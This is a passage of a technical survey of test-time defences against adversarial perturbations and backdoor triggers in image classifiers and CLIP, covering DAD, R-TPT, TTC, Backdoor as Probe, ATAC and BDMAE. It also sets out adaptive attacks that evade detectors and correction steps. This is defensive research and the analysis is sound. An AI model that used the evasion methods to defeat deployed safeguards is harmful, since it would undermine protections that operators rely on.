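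In Nayak and colleagues' own tests, another data-free defence, DIDIP, kept 83.1% accuracy against PGD on a ResNet-50, compared with 48.51% for DAD++. But DIDIP fits a new network to every image in order to reconstruct it, and it took 157 minutes to process 800 images, while DAD++ took 1.7 minutes.

### What happens when attacks are rare

In the main experiments, the detector adapted to a set that paired the clean test images with their adversarial versions, so about half the inputs were adversarial. The diversity term in the loss rewards an even split between the two classes. Neither paper tested a stream in which attacks are rare, where this term could push the detector to flag clean images as adversarial.

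Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are adversarial. A detector that classifies every input correctly with complete confidence has an average entropy of 0. The entropy of its average prediction is 0.056, so the first two terms of the loss add up to −0.045. A detector that confidently flags half the inputs gets −0.555, which is better because a lower loss is better, although at least 4,900 of its 5,000 alarms are false. The pseudo-labels may not prevent this, because they depend on the detector's own predictions.

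The gradient points the same way. Let q be the average probability of "adversarial" over all inputs, and p the probability for one of them. If each prediction could change independently, the first two terms would push that input towards "adversarial" whenever

ln((1 − p)/p) < 0.8 · ln((1 − q)/q)

At q = 0.5 the threshold for p is 50%, which is correct. At q = 0.01 it is only about 2.5%, so the loss would turn a clean input with a 4% probability of being adversarial into a false alarm. A pseudo-label of "clean" raises the threshold only to about 3.3%. A real detector is less free to change each prediction, because all its predictions share the same weights, and the loss might not change it much if it already separates the two groups well.

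The nearest evidence comes from tests of DAD++ with twice as many adversarial inputs as clean ones, and then with twice as many clean inputs as adversarial ones. With AutoAttack, the share of clean inputs that the detector recognised fell from 99.04% in the first test to 93.34% in the second on CIFAR-10, and from 96.21% to 77.14% on CUB. With PGD, it fell on CIFAR-10 but rose on CUB.

Even if the detector stayed as accurate as it was on balanced data, false alarms could outweigh the benefit. In the PGD results for DAD on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean inputs falls by 4.06 points. If 100 of 10,000 inputs were adversarial, DAD would classify about 402 fewer clean inputs correctly and about 36 more adversarial ones. The gains would equal the losses if roughly 10% of the inputs were adversarial. With the AutoAttack results, or those of the best DAD++ detector, the gains would still slightly exceed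 the losses at 1%. An operator might also accept many ordinary errors to prevent one successful attack.

### Attackers who know about the detector and the filter

Neither paper reports an attack on the detector and the correction step together. All the perturbations target the undefended classifier, so the attacker has no reason to evade the detector or avoid high frequencies.

Some results suggest that such attacks are very easy to detect. In six experiments on photographs of office objects, with a detector that started from CIFAR-10, DAD++ flagged a share of AutoAttack images identical to the classifier's clean accuracy (74.68% in one experiment). AutoAttack leaves images unaltered if the classifier already misclassifies them, so the detector seems to have caught every altered image and passed the rest. AutoAttack's examples often lie just across a class boundary, which may give them unusual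 logits.

An attacker who knows about DAD could try at least three things:

- The detector is a small differentiable network, so the attacker can add its output to the loss and look for a perturbation that changes the label while the logits still look clean. An attacker who can't see the adapted weights could train and adapt a similar detector.
- The attacker can restrict the perturbation to low frequencies. If it fits within radius 4, every larger radius lets it through. The search may then fall back to radius 2, where little of the object remains.
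- The attacker can leave the correct label in place and merely make the image look adversarial. The correction step then searches for a version with a different label, and so produces the error itself.

Low-frequency attacks do not always work. *Resilience of Entropy Model in Distributed Neural Networks* (2024) tests a filter against a different kind of attack, which increases the amount of data a network must transmit. The attacker removed the high frequencies from the gradient before each step, and the filter still reduced the data by 67.75%. That result is weak evidence about classification, but the same attack would be a simple test for DAD. Kassis and colleagues succeeded against DiffPure with smooth perturbations, which is a more worrying precedent.

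*One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) introduces another two-part defence and includes a white-box attack on the entire mechanism. DAD's 37.37% has not passed such a test, so it warrants the same caution as the reported figures that Croce and colleagues re-tested, most of which fell.

### A later test on medical images

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested DAD on medical images, the kind of private data that motivates the data-free setting. Their own method, DataFreeShield, retrains the classifier, so it is not a test-time defence. It adjusts random noise until the classifier assigns a chosen label and the activations match the statistics stored in the batch-normalisation layers, then uses the resulting synthetic images for adversarial training. Those statistics describe the original training data, so the method is data-free in a looser sense than DAD.

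The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 on four datasets with a budget of 8/255.

| Dataset | DAD, clean | DAD, PGD | DAD, AutoAttack | DataFreeShield, clean | DataFreeShield, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue | 55.86% | 22.90% | 4.38% | 32.07% | 31.57% |
| Blood | 91.96% | 17.25% | 0.00% | 59.89% | 19.29% |
| Path | 91.28% | 15.54% | 0.21% | 33.06% | 25.38% |
| OrganC | 80.19% | 31.22% | 12.57% | 83.35% | 42.56% |

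On medical images, DAD did far worse against AutoAttack than against PGD, whereas on CIFAR-10 it had done about equally well against both. AutoAttack may have targeted the whole defence this time, or the detector may have missed its perturbations on medical images. Lee and colleagues attribute the poor results of test-time defences to the large difference between medical and general images. Retraining made the models much more robust, but on three of the four datasets their clean accuracy was too low for most practical purposes.

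Lee and colleagues also object that DAD's use of test data "could be regarded as a data leak". A deployed defender sees unlabelled inputs, so learning from them is legitimate. The balanced mixture of clean and adversarial images is a more serious problem because a real defender can't arrange it.

### Other data-free defences

DAD needs the classifier's logits, which many online services hide. *Data-free Defense of Black Box Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes a defence for this case, called DBMA. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, by Choi, Jeong and colleagues, uses a text-to-image model as the denoiser and adapts it with a few images that the model generates itself. The defender needs no data, but the text-to-image model was trained on a large amount of it. *FERD* (2025), like related work, trains a new network to imitate an existing robust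 one without the original data, so it doesn't help a defender whose only model is vulnerable.

Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, avoid filtering because it can destroy useful information. They make slightly shifted copies of the image, compute the network's internal features for each copy, then realign and combine those features. The method needs no training or detector, and it recovered up to 68.1% of the accuracy lost to attacks on image classification. It also works for tasks such as estimating depth from a photograph.

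Later defences for CLIP also decide how much to correct each input. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) decides separately whether to intervene and how strongly, without the adaptation set that DAD requires. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) also decides when to intervene, but its evaluation assumes attackers don't know about the defence, so the attacks target the undefended CLIP model.

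## Test-time defences for the image-text model CLIP

DAD protects a classifier with a fixed list of classes. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, lets the user supply the list. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector called an embedding. OpenAI trained them on 400 million images with captions, so that an image and a matching caption get similar embeddings. To classify an image, the user writes a prompt for each class, usually "a photo of a" followed by the class name. CLIP then picks the class whose prompt is most similar to the image. The probability of class c is

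p_c = exp(cos(f, g_c) / 0.01) / Σⱼ exp(cos(f, gⱼ) / 0.01)

where f is the image's embedding, g_c is the embedding of the prompt for class c, and cos is the cosine similarity. Dividing by 0.01 magnifies small differences. If an image has a similarity of 0.27 to the prompt for "cat" and 0.25 to the one for "dog", and there are no other classes, CLIP is 88% confident in "cat". An attacker who shifts each similarity by slightly more than 0.01 reverses the answer.

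Adversarial training improves CLIP's robustness but damages the flexibility that makes it useful. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, adversarially trained CLIP on TinyImageNet with an existing method, TeCoA, and tested it on 16 other datasets. Average robust accuracy rose from 2.7% to 26.5% under attacks with a perturbation budget of 1/255, but clean accuracy fell from 61.5% to 40.3%. Few users could afford to train such a model from scratch. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) point out in *R-TPT* that most users choose from a handful of public versions, which attackers can also download.

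### R-TPT: tuning the prompt for each image

R-TPT, short for "robust test-time prompt tuning", leaves CLIP's encoders unchanged and adjusts the prompt for one image at a time.

1. The defender makes randomly altered copies of the image. The copies and the original are called views, and the main experiments used batches of 64.
2. The defender selects the views with the lowest entropy and takes one gradient step on the prompt to lower their entropy further. The step changes the four word vectors that initially stand for "a photo of a".
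3. CLIP classifies every view with the new prompt, and the defender combines the predictions, giving more weight to views that seem reliable.

The second step applies Tent's objective to a prompt instead of normalisation layers. An earlier method for clean images, test-time prompt tuning (TPT), also did this, but it minimised the entropy of the average prediction p̄ over the selected views B. Sheng and colleagues split that quantity into two parts:

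H(p̄) = (1/|B|) Σ_b [H(p_b) + KL(p_b ‖ p̄)]

H(p_b) is the entropy of the prediction for view b. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much a view's prediction differs from the average. Minimising it makes the views agree. This does little harm on a clean image, where the selected views mostly agree already. On an attacked image, CLIP usually gives the original view a confident wrong label, so that view is likely to pass the entropy selection and distort the average. Minimising the KL term then moves the other views' predictions towards the wrong label. R-TPT drops this term and minimises only the entropy of each view's prediction.

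Suppose there are two classes and three selected views, and CLIP gives the true class a probability of 1% for the attacked original and 70% and 60% for two altered copies. The average is 43.7%, which favours the wrong class. If a change to the prompt shifted the gap between the two logits equally for all three views, one gradient step to reduce the entropy of the average prediction, with a learning rate of 1, would move each gap by 0.04 towards the wrong class. A step to reduce the average of the three separate entropies would move each gap by 0.08 towards the true class. The attacked view has little influence on this second step because the gradient of its entropy is close to zero when CLIP is almost certain.

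To combine the views, R-TPT computes a reliability score for each one:

rᵢ = average of cos(fᵢ, f_k) over the K views k most similar to view i

A softmax turns these scores into weights. The attacked original tends to lie apart from its altered copies in embedding space, so it gets a low weight. The formula as printed distinguishes views only weakly, since a view scoring 0.5 would still get two thirds of the weight of a view scoring 0.9. The software presumably scales the scores before the softmax.

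### Most of R-TPT's robustness comes from averaging

Sheng and colleagues tested each component on eight datasets with specialised classes, such as car models and flower species. They used a ResNet-50 version of CLIP and a seven-step PGD attack with a budget of 1/255.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 53.2% | 2.4% |
| Prompt tuning only | 55.2% | 3.6% |
| Plain average of the views | 50.6% | 41.3% |
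| Plain average and prompt tuning | 53.3% | 44.3% |
| Weighted average | 51.6% | 44.3% |
| Weighted average and prompt tuning (R-TPT) | 53.7% | 45.8% |

Averaging predictions over altered copies accounts for 38.9 of the 43.4 points. Entropy minimisation adds little robustness and mainly recovers the clean accuracy lost through averaging. The row for prompt tuning alone exactly matches the paper's results for the older TPT, and no row combines the average with TPT's original objective, so it is unclear how much R-TPT gains from dropping the KL term.

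A dataset of aircraft photographs distorts these averages because the attack apparently did not run on it. Each method's robust accuracy there equals its clean accuracy, and CLIP alone scores 15.7% on both. Without this dataset, the average robust accuracy would be 0.5% for CLIP and 49.9% for R-TPT.

The defence also worked against a stronger attack. With 100 PGD steps, a budget of 4/255 and a larger CLIP model, robust accuracy on the same eight datasets was 41.2%, compared with 33.7% for plain averaging. R-TPT's main drawback is its running time of 0.58 seconds per image. Reducing the batch to 16 views cut this to 0.20 seconds but lowered robust accuracy by one point on UCF101, a set of human-action images.

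### TTC: pushing an image away from its own embedding

Xing and colleagues change the image instead of the prompt. Their method, test-time counterattack (TTC), assumes that an attack has moved the image to a bad place in embedding space, and looks for a perturbation that takes it as far away as possible:

maximise ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖₂ over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255

E is CLIP's image encoder. The defender solves this optimisation problem with PGD, as an attacker would, but needs no label. Alfarra and colleagues' anti-adversary defence did the reverse by making the model more confident in its first answer.

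Nothing in the objective favours the true class. It can still help if the wrong answer depends on a finely tuned perturbation, because moving the embedding in almost any direction may then weaken the attack more than it weakens the image's real content. On a clean image, though, the counterattack moves the embedding away from a place that was probably right. TTC therefore adds random noise n of up to 4/255 to the image and measures how far the embedding moves:

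τ = ‖E(x + n) − E(x)‖₂ / ‖E(x)‖₂

If τ is at least 0.2, TTC stops there and CLIP classifies the noisy image. If τ is lower, TTC carries out the counterattack.

The rule relies on an observation that Xing and colleagues call "false stability". When they added a little random noise, the embeddings of attacked images moved less than those of clean ones. With much stronger noise, the embeddings of attacked images moved disproportionately far. Their informal explanation is that PGD moves an image along the directions to which the encoder is most sensitive, and random noise has only a tiny component in those directions.

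The final perturbation is a weighted average of the starting noise and the result of each PGD step, with later steps weighted more heavily. With two steps, the weights are about 2% for the starting noise, 12% for the first step and 87% for the second.

Xing and colleagues attacked undefended CLIP with ten PGD steps. They used two counterattack steps for the smaller budget and five for the larger. Each pair of figures gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

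| Test | Attack budget | CLIP alone | TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 datasets | 1/255 | 61.5% / 2.7% | 59.8% / 39.2% |
| ImageNet | 1/255 | 59.7% / 1.2% | 49.4% / 38.4% |
| Average of 16 datasets | 4/255 | 61.5% / 0.1% | 56.0% / 20.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 59.7% / 0.0% | 34.0% / 12.7% |

Random noise of the same size gave an average robust accuracy of only 3.9% with the smaller budget, so most of the improvement came from the counterattack itself. Xing and colleagues also adapted two older defences to CLIP. Alfarra's reached 12.0% and Wu's reached 13.8%.

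TTC's average loss of clean accuracy is small, but on ImageNet five counterattack steps lowered clean accuracy by almost 26 points. One threshold does not suit every dataset. On CIFAR-10, TTC's clean accuracy was 81.18%, exactly the same as with random noise, so the rule seems not to have triggered a counterattack on any clean image. But it also missed many attacked images. Raising the threshold to 0.4 increased robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 28.8% to 52.4%, but average clean accuracy over the 16 datasets fell to 47.8%.

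Choosing the number of steps is similarly difficult because the best number depends on a budget the defender does not know. Xing and colleagues recommend at most three steps when this budget is unknown.

### Changes to the counterattack

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FPT-Noise*, replaced TTC's test for attacked images with one that uses two strengths of noise:

τ = (‖E(x + n₃₂) − E(x)‖₂ − ‖E(x + n₄) − E(x)‖₂) / ‖E(x)‖₂

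The subscripts give the strength of the noise in units of 1/255. Weak noise has little effect on an attacked image but strong noise has a large effect, so the difference is large. FPT-Noise also adjusts the strength of the counterattack to each image, then averages the predictions over flipped and cropped copies.

Deng and colleagues found that TTC is much less robust to AutoAttack than to PGD. With a budget of 1/255, its average robust accuracy on the 16 datasets was 39.2% under PGD but 6.9% under AutoAttack. FPT-Noise scored 55.1% under PGD and 56.9% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack's examples often lie just across a class boundary, so they might not be stable enough to trigger TTC's counterattack, although Deng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

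Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, blame TTC's failures on two design choices: it takes its guidance from the attacked image alone, and it either counterattacks fully or not at all. Their method, MAC, runs a counterattack on several altered copies and scales each one by a weight

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − d₀)/T))

where d measures how far a further random alteration moves that copy's embedding. The constant d₀ sets where the weight reaches one half, and T sets how sharply it rises. On Caltech101, a collection of photographs of objects, TTC's accuracy was 78.8% against a one-step attack with a budget of 1/255, but 26.3% against 100 steps with a budget of 4/255. MAC scored 82.0% and 80.6%.

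Other variants change different parts of the process. TTP (December 2025) pads the image to detect attacks, A-TPT (May 2026) works on the model's attention, and SS-TPT (June 2026) accounts for the quality of the views.

### Backdoor as Probe: a backdoor that belongs to the defender

In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) detect attacks by planting their own backdoor in CLIP's image encoder. Its trigger is the typical change that an adversarial perturbation causes inside the network, rather than a pattern in the image.

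The defender prepares the model in advance with 1,000 ImageNet images and PGD versions of them. The average difference between their activations in one layer gives a direction t, and the method emphasises components of t that clean images rarely use. The defender also chooses an output direction y, derived from an arbitrary phrase such as "a white teapot". One change to the layer's weight matrix W connects the two:

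W' = W + y tᵀ / ‖t‖²

For an activation h, the change adds y (t·h)/‖t‖² to the layer's output, which is y when h equals t and zero when h is at right angles to t. The defender measures how strongly each image activates y and corrects those above a fixed threshold, the 95th percentile for clean ImageNet images. About one in twenty of these clean images is therefore corrected unnecessarily.

The correction takes two steps with TTC's objective, then one step back towards the activations typical of clean images. Over 16 datasets, average robust accuracy was 52.3% with all three steps and 22.3% without the two TTC steps. TTC's counterattack therefore seems effective when applied to the right images. A selective defence is also fast. Backdoor as Probe needed 3.75 milliseconds for a clean image and 57 for an attacked one, while R-TPT needed about 176 for either.

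The benefit was much smaller for LLaVA, a chatbot that uses CLIP's image encoder. Wang and colleagues had it describe 100 photographs that an attacker had altered by up to 16/255. A language model scored how closely each caption matched the meaning of the correct one. Backdoor as Probe raised the score from 21.1 to 24.6 out of 100 for one attack and from 19.1 to 23.6 for another.

### A common comparison on ImageNet

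Results from different papers are hard to compare because the attacks, budgets and CLIP models vary. Wang and colleagues ran several defences under the same conditions, with ten PGD steps and a budget of 1/255. The table gives clean and robust accuracy on ImageNet for three sizes of CLIP.

| Defence | Small (ViT-B/32) | Medium (ViT-B/16) | Large (ViT-L/14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% / 0.2% | 63.9% / 0.0% | 68.1% / 0.6% |
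| R-TPT | 57.4% / 30.2% | 66.7% / 51.0% | 71.2% / 60.0% |
| TTC | 44.0% / 24.6% | 40.9% / 27.8% | 54.7% / 35.8% |
| Backdoor as Probe | 53.4% / 43.6% | 60.3% / 39.6% | 65.9% / 60.7% |

On the large model, R-TPT and Backdoor as Probe are about equally robust, and R-TPT has higher clean accuracy. Backdoor as Probe is 13 points more robust on the small model but 11 points less robust on the medium one, so neither is clearly better. TTC is the least robust on all three models and loses far more clean accuracy than the other two.

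The comparison may be unfair to TTC. Xing and colleagues had measured 49.4% and 38.4% for it on ImageNet with the same number of PGD steps and the same budget, apparently using the small model. Backdoor as Probe also had an advantage on this dataset because the defender had prepared it with ImageNet images and the same attack.

The differences between the defences widened under stronger attacks. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, TTC's average robust accuracy was below 1% on all four groups of datasets. Backdoor as Probe scored 35.3% on general object recognition, compared with 28.4% for R-TPT. On fine-grained classes, such as breeds of pets and models of cars, R-TPT scored 42.8% and Backdoor as Probe 17.4%.

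### ATAC: when attacked images are easier than clean ones

Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, skip the image and the prompt and correct the embedding directly. The defender makes five copies of the image, one flipped and four rotated by up to 30 degrees. The difference between each copy's embedding and the original's gives a vector dᵢ, and these average to d̄. If the five vectors point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity to d̄ above 0.85, the defender assumes an attack and replaces the embedding f with

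f* = f + 7d̄

Su and Balogh assume that flipping and rotating weaken the perturbation, so d̄ should point back towards the image's real content. (The paper defines dᵢ as the original minus the copy, which would push the embedding further from the copies. This is probably a sign error.)

The factor of 7 lets ATAC correct an image even when CLIP misclassifies every copy. Suppose the attacked image is more similar to the wrong prompt than to the right one by 0.06, and the copies are by 0.04 on average. ATAC multiplies this shift of 0.02 by 7, and the resulting 0.14 turns the right prompt's deficit of 0.06 into a lead of 0.08. Averaging CLIP's predictions over the copies would still give the wrong answer.

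Against a ten-step PGD attack on the undefended model with a budget of 4/255, ATAC averaged 80.9% robust accuracy on 13 datasets, compared with 33.1% for R-TPT and 19.7% for TTC. Its clean accuracy was only 60.2%. On CIFAR-100, it correctly classified 86.3% of attacked images but 52.7% of clean ones.

A defence should not do better on attacked images than on clean ones. Su and Balogh traced ATAC's better results on attacked images to the attack itself. Ordinary PGD uses the true label to choose the direction of the perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about that label. ATAC reverses the perturbation and recovers the label, even for some images that CLIP would have misclassified without an attack.

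They confirmed this on six datasets by changing how much the attack reveals. Robust accuracy was 80.9% under ordinary PGD. It fell to 54.1% when PGD stopped as soon as the label changed, and to 35.4% when PGD aimed at a particular wrong class instead of away from the true one. When they raised the budget to 127.5/255, accuracy rose to 88.7%. An attacker with that budget can turn any photograph into a uniform grey square, which a classifier can only guess at. The 88.7% therefore reflects a weakness in the attack, and much of the 80.9% must as well.

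Other published results may have the same cause. For example, Backdoor as Probe classified 22.4% of attacked aircraft photographs correctly on the medium model, but only 20.7% of clean ones.

### What happens when the attacker knows

Most of these figures assume an attacker who knows CLIP but not the defence. Deng and colleagues give their attackers the model's weights and gradients but assume they are "unaware of any Test-Time defense operations". Xing and colleagues make the same assumption. Sheng and colleagues also compute their attacks on CLIP before adaptation, and argue that real attackers rely on public models and do not know the operator's method. Kerckhoffs' principle requires assuming that the attacker does know the defence, and the 2022 re-evaluation by Croce and colleagues showed how much robust accuracy can depend on this assumption.

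Xing and colleagues sketched an adaptive attack on TTC but reported no results for it. The counterattack is an optimisation, but the attacker can approximate it with a single gradient step and include that step in the loss. The attacker then uses PGD to search for a perturbation that still fools CLIP after the counterattack.

Su and Balogh tested TTC and ATAC against two adaptive attacks each, with a budget of 4/255. The "lure" attack on ATAC is designed to trigger the correction and maximises the loss of the whole procedure, averaged over random transformations. The "avoid" attack is designed to fool CLIP directly without triggering the correction. The attacks on TTC similarly decrease or increase the distance between the embeddings of the image and its counterattacked version. The table gives robust accuracy.

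| Dataset | TTC, ordinary PGD | TTC, lure | TTC, avoid | ATAC, ordinary PGD | ATAC, lure | ATAC, avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 9.1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 86.3% | 5.8% | 11.3% |
| Caltech256 | 27.3% | 4.6% | 8.8% | 90.9% | 15.8% | 47.5% |
| OxfordPets | 24.6% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 87.5% | 10.8% | 45.8% |
| StanfordCars | 12.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.8% | 4.2% | 18.3% |
| EuroSAT | 13.6% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 66.6% | 6.3% | 9.2% |
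| DTD | 11.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 76.1% | 3.3% | 15.4% |
| Average | 16.5% | 1.1% | 2.4% | 79.7% | 7.7% | 24.6% |

The averages here were calculated from the six rows and differ slightly from those printed in the paper. The samples were probably small, since every adaptive result is a multiple of 1/240.

An informed attacker will use the stronger attack, so the relevant averages are 1.1% for TTC and 7.7% for ATAC. Su and Balogh call ATAC's remaining robustness "nontrivial" and add that attacking it takes longer than attacking TTC. But attacking ATAC took only 0.65 seconds per image, which is unlikely to deter an attacker.

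The avoid attack did worse than the lure attack against ATAC because its two objectives conflict. Pushing an image away from its true label aligns the difference vectors, which triggers the correction. The lure attack has no such conflict, since it can allow the correction and search for a perturbation that flipping and rotating do not weaken.

Backdoor as Probe has so far lost less. Wang and colleagues gave the attacker the edited model and added a penalty for activating the probe:

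maximise L(f'(x + δ), y) − β · max(0, p(x + δ) − 1.93)

Here f' is the edited model, y is the true label, p is the strength of the probe's response, and 1.93 is the detection threshold. On ImageNet, with the medium model and a budget of 1/255, robust accuracy was 39.6% without the penalty (β = 0) and 27.2% with β at 0.1. It rose to 34.7% with β at 1, probably because the attacker then gave too much weight to avoiding detection.

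This result is not comparable with those for TTC and ATAC, where the budget was four times as large. The test was also lenient, because the attack took only ten steps and did not account for the correction that follows detection. Croce and colleagues recommend attacking the full defence, and a longer attack that did so would probably lower the 27.2%.

An attacker could apply the same advice to R-TPT. Most of its robustness comes from averaging over randomly altered views, so an attacker could use expectation over transformation. The prompt update is a single gradient step, which the attacker could differentiate through or approximate. The reliability weights might not help against such an attack. As Su and Balogh observe, misclassified views can also form a tight cluster, and R-TPT would then give those views the most weight.

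## BDMAE: removing backdoor triggers with a masked autoencoder

Sun and colleagues' BDMAE ("blind defense with masked autoencoder") finds a local backdoor trigger and replaces those few pixels, leaving the rest of the image alone. This is possible because the trigger sits in one place. CLIP's defenders have to change the whole image, the prompt or the embedding, since the perturbations that fool CLIP spread over the whole image.

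The defender sees only the model's predicted label for each image and has no other data for the task. Earlier black-box methods mostly tried to detect backdoored models and reject their predictions. BDMAE aims to recover the true label of every image, whether or not the image or the model is compromised, so it must also preserve correct predictions on clean images and from clean models.

### Scoring each patch

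A defender can look for a trigger by covering part of the image and checking whether the label changes. This is difficult because a trigger can have any shape, size and position, and covering a large area also hides the object. BDMAE uses a masked autoencoder to help with both problems. It resizes each image to 224 × 224 pixels and divides it into a 14 × 14 grid, so the defender searches 196 patches instead of 50,176 pixels. The autoencoder, a public one trained on ImageNet, can usually restore a recognisable image from 49 visible patches when the other 147 (75%) are hidden. A fully hidden trigger is unlikely to reappear, because the autoencoder can't predict a stray sticker from the rest of a photograph.

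The defender draws 25 random masks in five rounds of five, restores the image under each mask and classifies the result with the model. Every patch then gets two scores.

The image score measures how different a patch looks after restoration. In each round, the defender assembles a picture from restored patches only and compares it with the input using SSIM, the similarity index that DAD also uses. For two small windows u and v, one from each picture,

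SSIM = (2μᵤμᵥ + c₁)(2σᵤᵥ + c₂) / ((μᵤ² + μᵥ² + c₁)(σᵤ² + σᵥ² + c₂))

where μ is the mean brightness of a window, σ² its variance, σᵤᵥ the covariance of the two windows, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants. The image score is 1 − SSIM, averaged over the five rounds. A perfectly restored patch scores 0. If the autoencoder replaces a checkerboard trigger with an unrelated texture of similar brightness, the covariance is close to zero and the score is close to 1.

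A patch's label score is the share of the 25 masks that both hid the patch and changed the model's label. Suppose the trigger occupies one patch and the label changes only when a mask hides that patch. A random mask hides it with probability 147/196, or 0.75, so the trigger patch scores 0.75 on average. Any clean patch scores about 0.56, because masks that hide the trigger usually hide the clean patch too.

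Now suppose the trigger occupies four patches and works unless a mask hides all four. The probability of that is

(147/196) × (146/195) × (145/194) × (144/193) ≈ 0.31

The trigger patches now score 0.31 on average, and clean patches score 0.23. If the 25 masks were independent, about 24 of the 192 clean patches would tie with the trigger, compared with about one in the single-patch case. The label score therefore suits small triggers, and Sun and colleagues rely on the image score for large ones.

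### Refining the scores and restoring the image

Both scores are noisy, so BDMAE refines each one with ten further tests, restricted to the most suspicious patches. For the label score, the number of these patches, L, is the sum of all the scores, about 46 in the four-patch example. If no mask changes the label, L is 0 and this refinement does nothing, which protects clean images.

Each test goes through three steps:

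1. The defender selects half of the L patches, starting with the one that has the highest score. A patch next to one already selected gets a bonus of 0.5, and a random factor between 0 and 1 then multiplies each candidate's total.
2. The autoencoder restores the selected patches, and the model labels the result.
3. If the label changes, the selected patches gain 0.05 and the other half lose 0.05. If the label stays the same, the selected patches lose 0.05 and the others gain it.

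The bonus reflects the assumption that most triggers are continuous. A random choice of 23 patches from 46 would include all four trigger patches only about 5% of the time, so most tests would provide very little information. Because the bonus is larger than the typical difference between scores, the selection tends to grow as a connected block that covers the whole trigger. When Sun and colleagues removed the bonus, accuracy fell on a backdoor whose triggers are irregular coloured curves.

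BDMAE then averages the two scores and restores the image at five thresholds: 0.6, 0.55, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4. At each threshold, the autoencoder replaces every patch with at least that score, and BDMAE averages the restored versions of each patch. A patch scoring 0.58 is the average of four restorations, a patch scoring 0.42 comes from one, and a patch scoring 0.3 keeps its original pixels. If more than a quarter of the patches reach the lowest threshold, BDMAE raises all five thresholds until at most a quarter do.

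The whole procedure takes about 47 label queries per image: one for the original, 25 for the random masks, 20 for refinement and one for the final prediction. This could be expensive with a cloud service that charges for each query.

### Results with small triggers

To test BDMAE, Sun and colleagues trained backdoored classifiers by adding a trigger to 10% of the training images. The triggers were white or coloured squares from one to three pixels wide and, for larger images, icons 15 pixels wide. The table gives results for the larger of two autoencoders, averaged over these triggers. GTSRB contains traffic signs, VGGFace2 contains faces, and the last three datasets are subsets of ImageNet with 10, 50 and 100 classes.

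| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, BDMAE | Accuracy on triggered images, no defence | Accuracy on triggered images, BDMAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 92.7% | 0.9% | 91.1% |
| GTSRB | 98.5% | 98.4% | 1.4% | 96.0% |
| VGGFace2 | 95.5% | 92.9% | 0.0% | 91.8% |
| ImageNet10 | 89.5% | 83.9% | 9.7% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet50 | 84.0% | 72.6% | 0.5% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet100 | 82.3% | 69.5% | 0.2% | 73.9% |

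On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, BDMAE recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy and barely lowers clean accuracy. On ImageNet100, it lowers clean accuracy by 12.8 points. The drop is about the same when the model has no backdoor, from 82.7% to 69.8%. If every error counts equally, BDMAE improves overall accuracy on ImageNet100 only when at least 15% of the inputs carry a trigger, compared with 0.7% on CIFAR-10.

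The image score causes much of the damage on ImageNet. Large photographs contain fine detail that the autoencoder can't reproduce, so even clean patches can have very low similarity and pass the thresholds. With an icon trigger on ImageNet100, the label score alone gave 73.2% accuracy on clean images and 76.3% on triggered ones. The image score alone gave 68.9% and 46.4%, and the two together gave 69.4% and 71.4%. The defender would have done better here without the image score, but can't know in advance that the trigger is small.

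BDMAE is more accurate on triggered than on clean images for ImageNet50 and ImageNet100, probably because of the label score. When a mask hides important parts of the object in a clean image, the label changes, so those parts get high scores and BDMAE replaces them. A triggered image keeps the attacker's label until a mask hides the trigger, so the high scores are mostly on the trigger.

The quality of the restoration matters too. With the smaller autoencoder, clean accuracy on ImageNet100 was only 59.0%.

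### Other ways to remove a local trigger

Sun and colleagues compared BDMAE with several other methods. Februus, from 2020, also finds and replaces the trigger, but it requires white-box access. It uses GradCAM, a technique based on the model's gradients, to find the region that contributes most to the predicted label. It then removes that region and fills it in with a generative network trained on similar images.

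Februus's weakness is that it depends on a threshold for removal. With a one-pixel coloured trigger on CIFAR-10, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 increased one version's clean accuracy from 85.1% to 90.8%, but reduced its accuracy on triggered images from 90.8% to 66.0%. Sun and colleagues gave Februus the best of three thresholds in each experiment, which a real defender could not do without labelled images. Even so, its clean accuracy on faces was only 65.5%. Februus removes the region that contributes most to the label, which on a clean photograph is probably the face itself.

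PatchCleanser hides parts of the image with rectangular masks in two rounds. If a first-round mask covers the whole trigger, the model should give the true label wherever the second mask goes, and PatchCleanser checks for this consistency. In practice, the second mask sometimes hides enough of the object to produce an unrelated label. The check then fails, and PatchCleanser falls back on the most common label from the first round, which is usually the attacker's. Sun and colleagues tried a variant that takes a vote over all the predictions when they are inconsistent. This removed most triggers but made many more mistakes on clean images.

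Blurring and ShrinkPad alter the whole image without looking for a trigger. ShrinkPad shrinks the image and pads it back to its original size at a random position, which moves and distorts the trigger.

Each pair of figures below gives clean accuracy, then accuracy on triggered images. The ShrinkPad figure for triggered ImageNet100 images was calculated by averaging the results for six triggers.

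| Defence | VGGFace2 | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% / 0.0% | 82.3% / 0.2% |
| Februus | 65.5% / 89.5% | Not tested |
| PatchCleanser | 93.0% / 43.0% | 78.9% / 43.4% |
| PatchCleanser, voting variant | 50.7% / 94.7% | 52.1% / 78.0% |
| Strong blurring | 95.2% / 10.4% | 76.0% / 51.6% |
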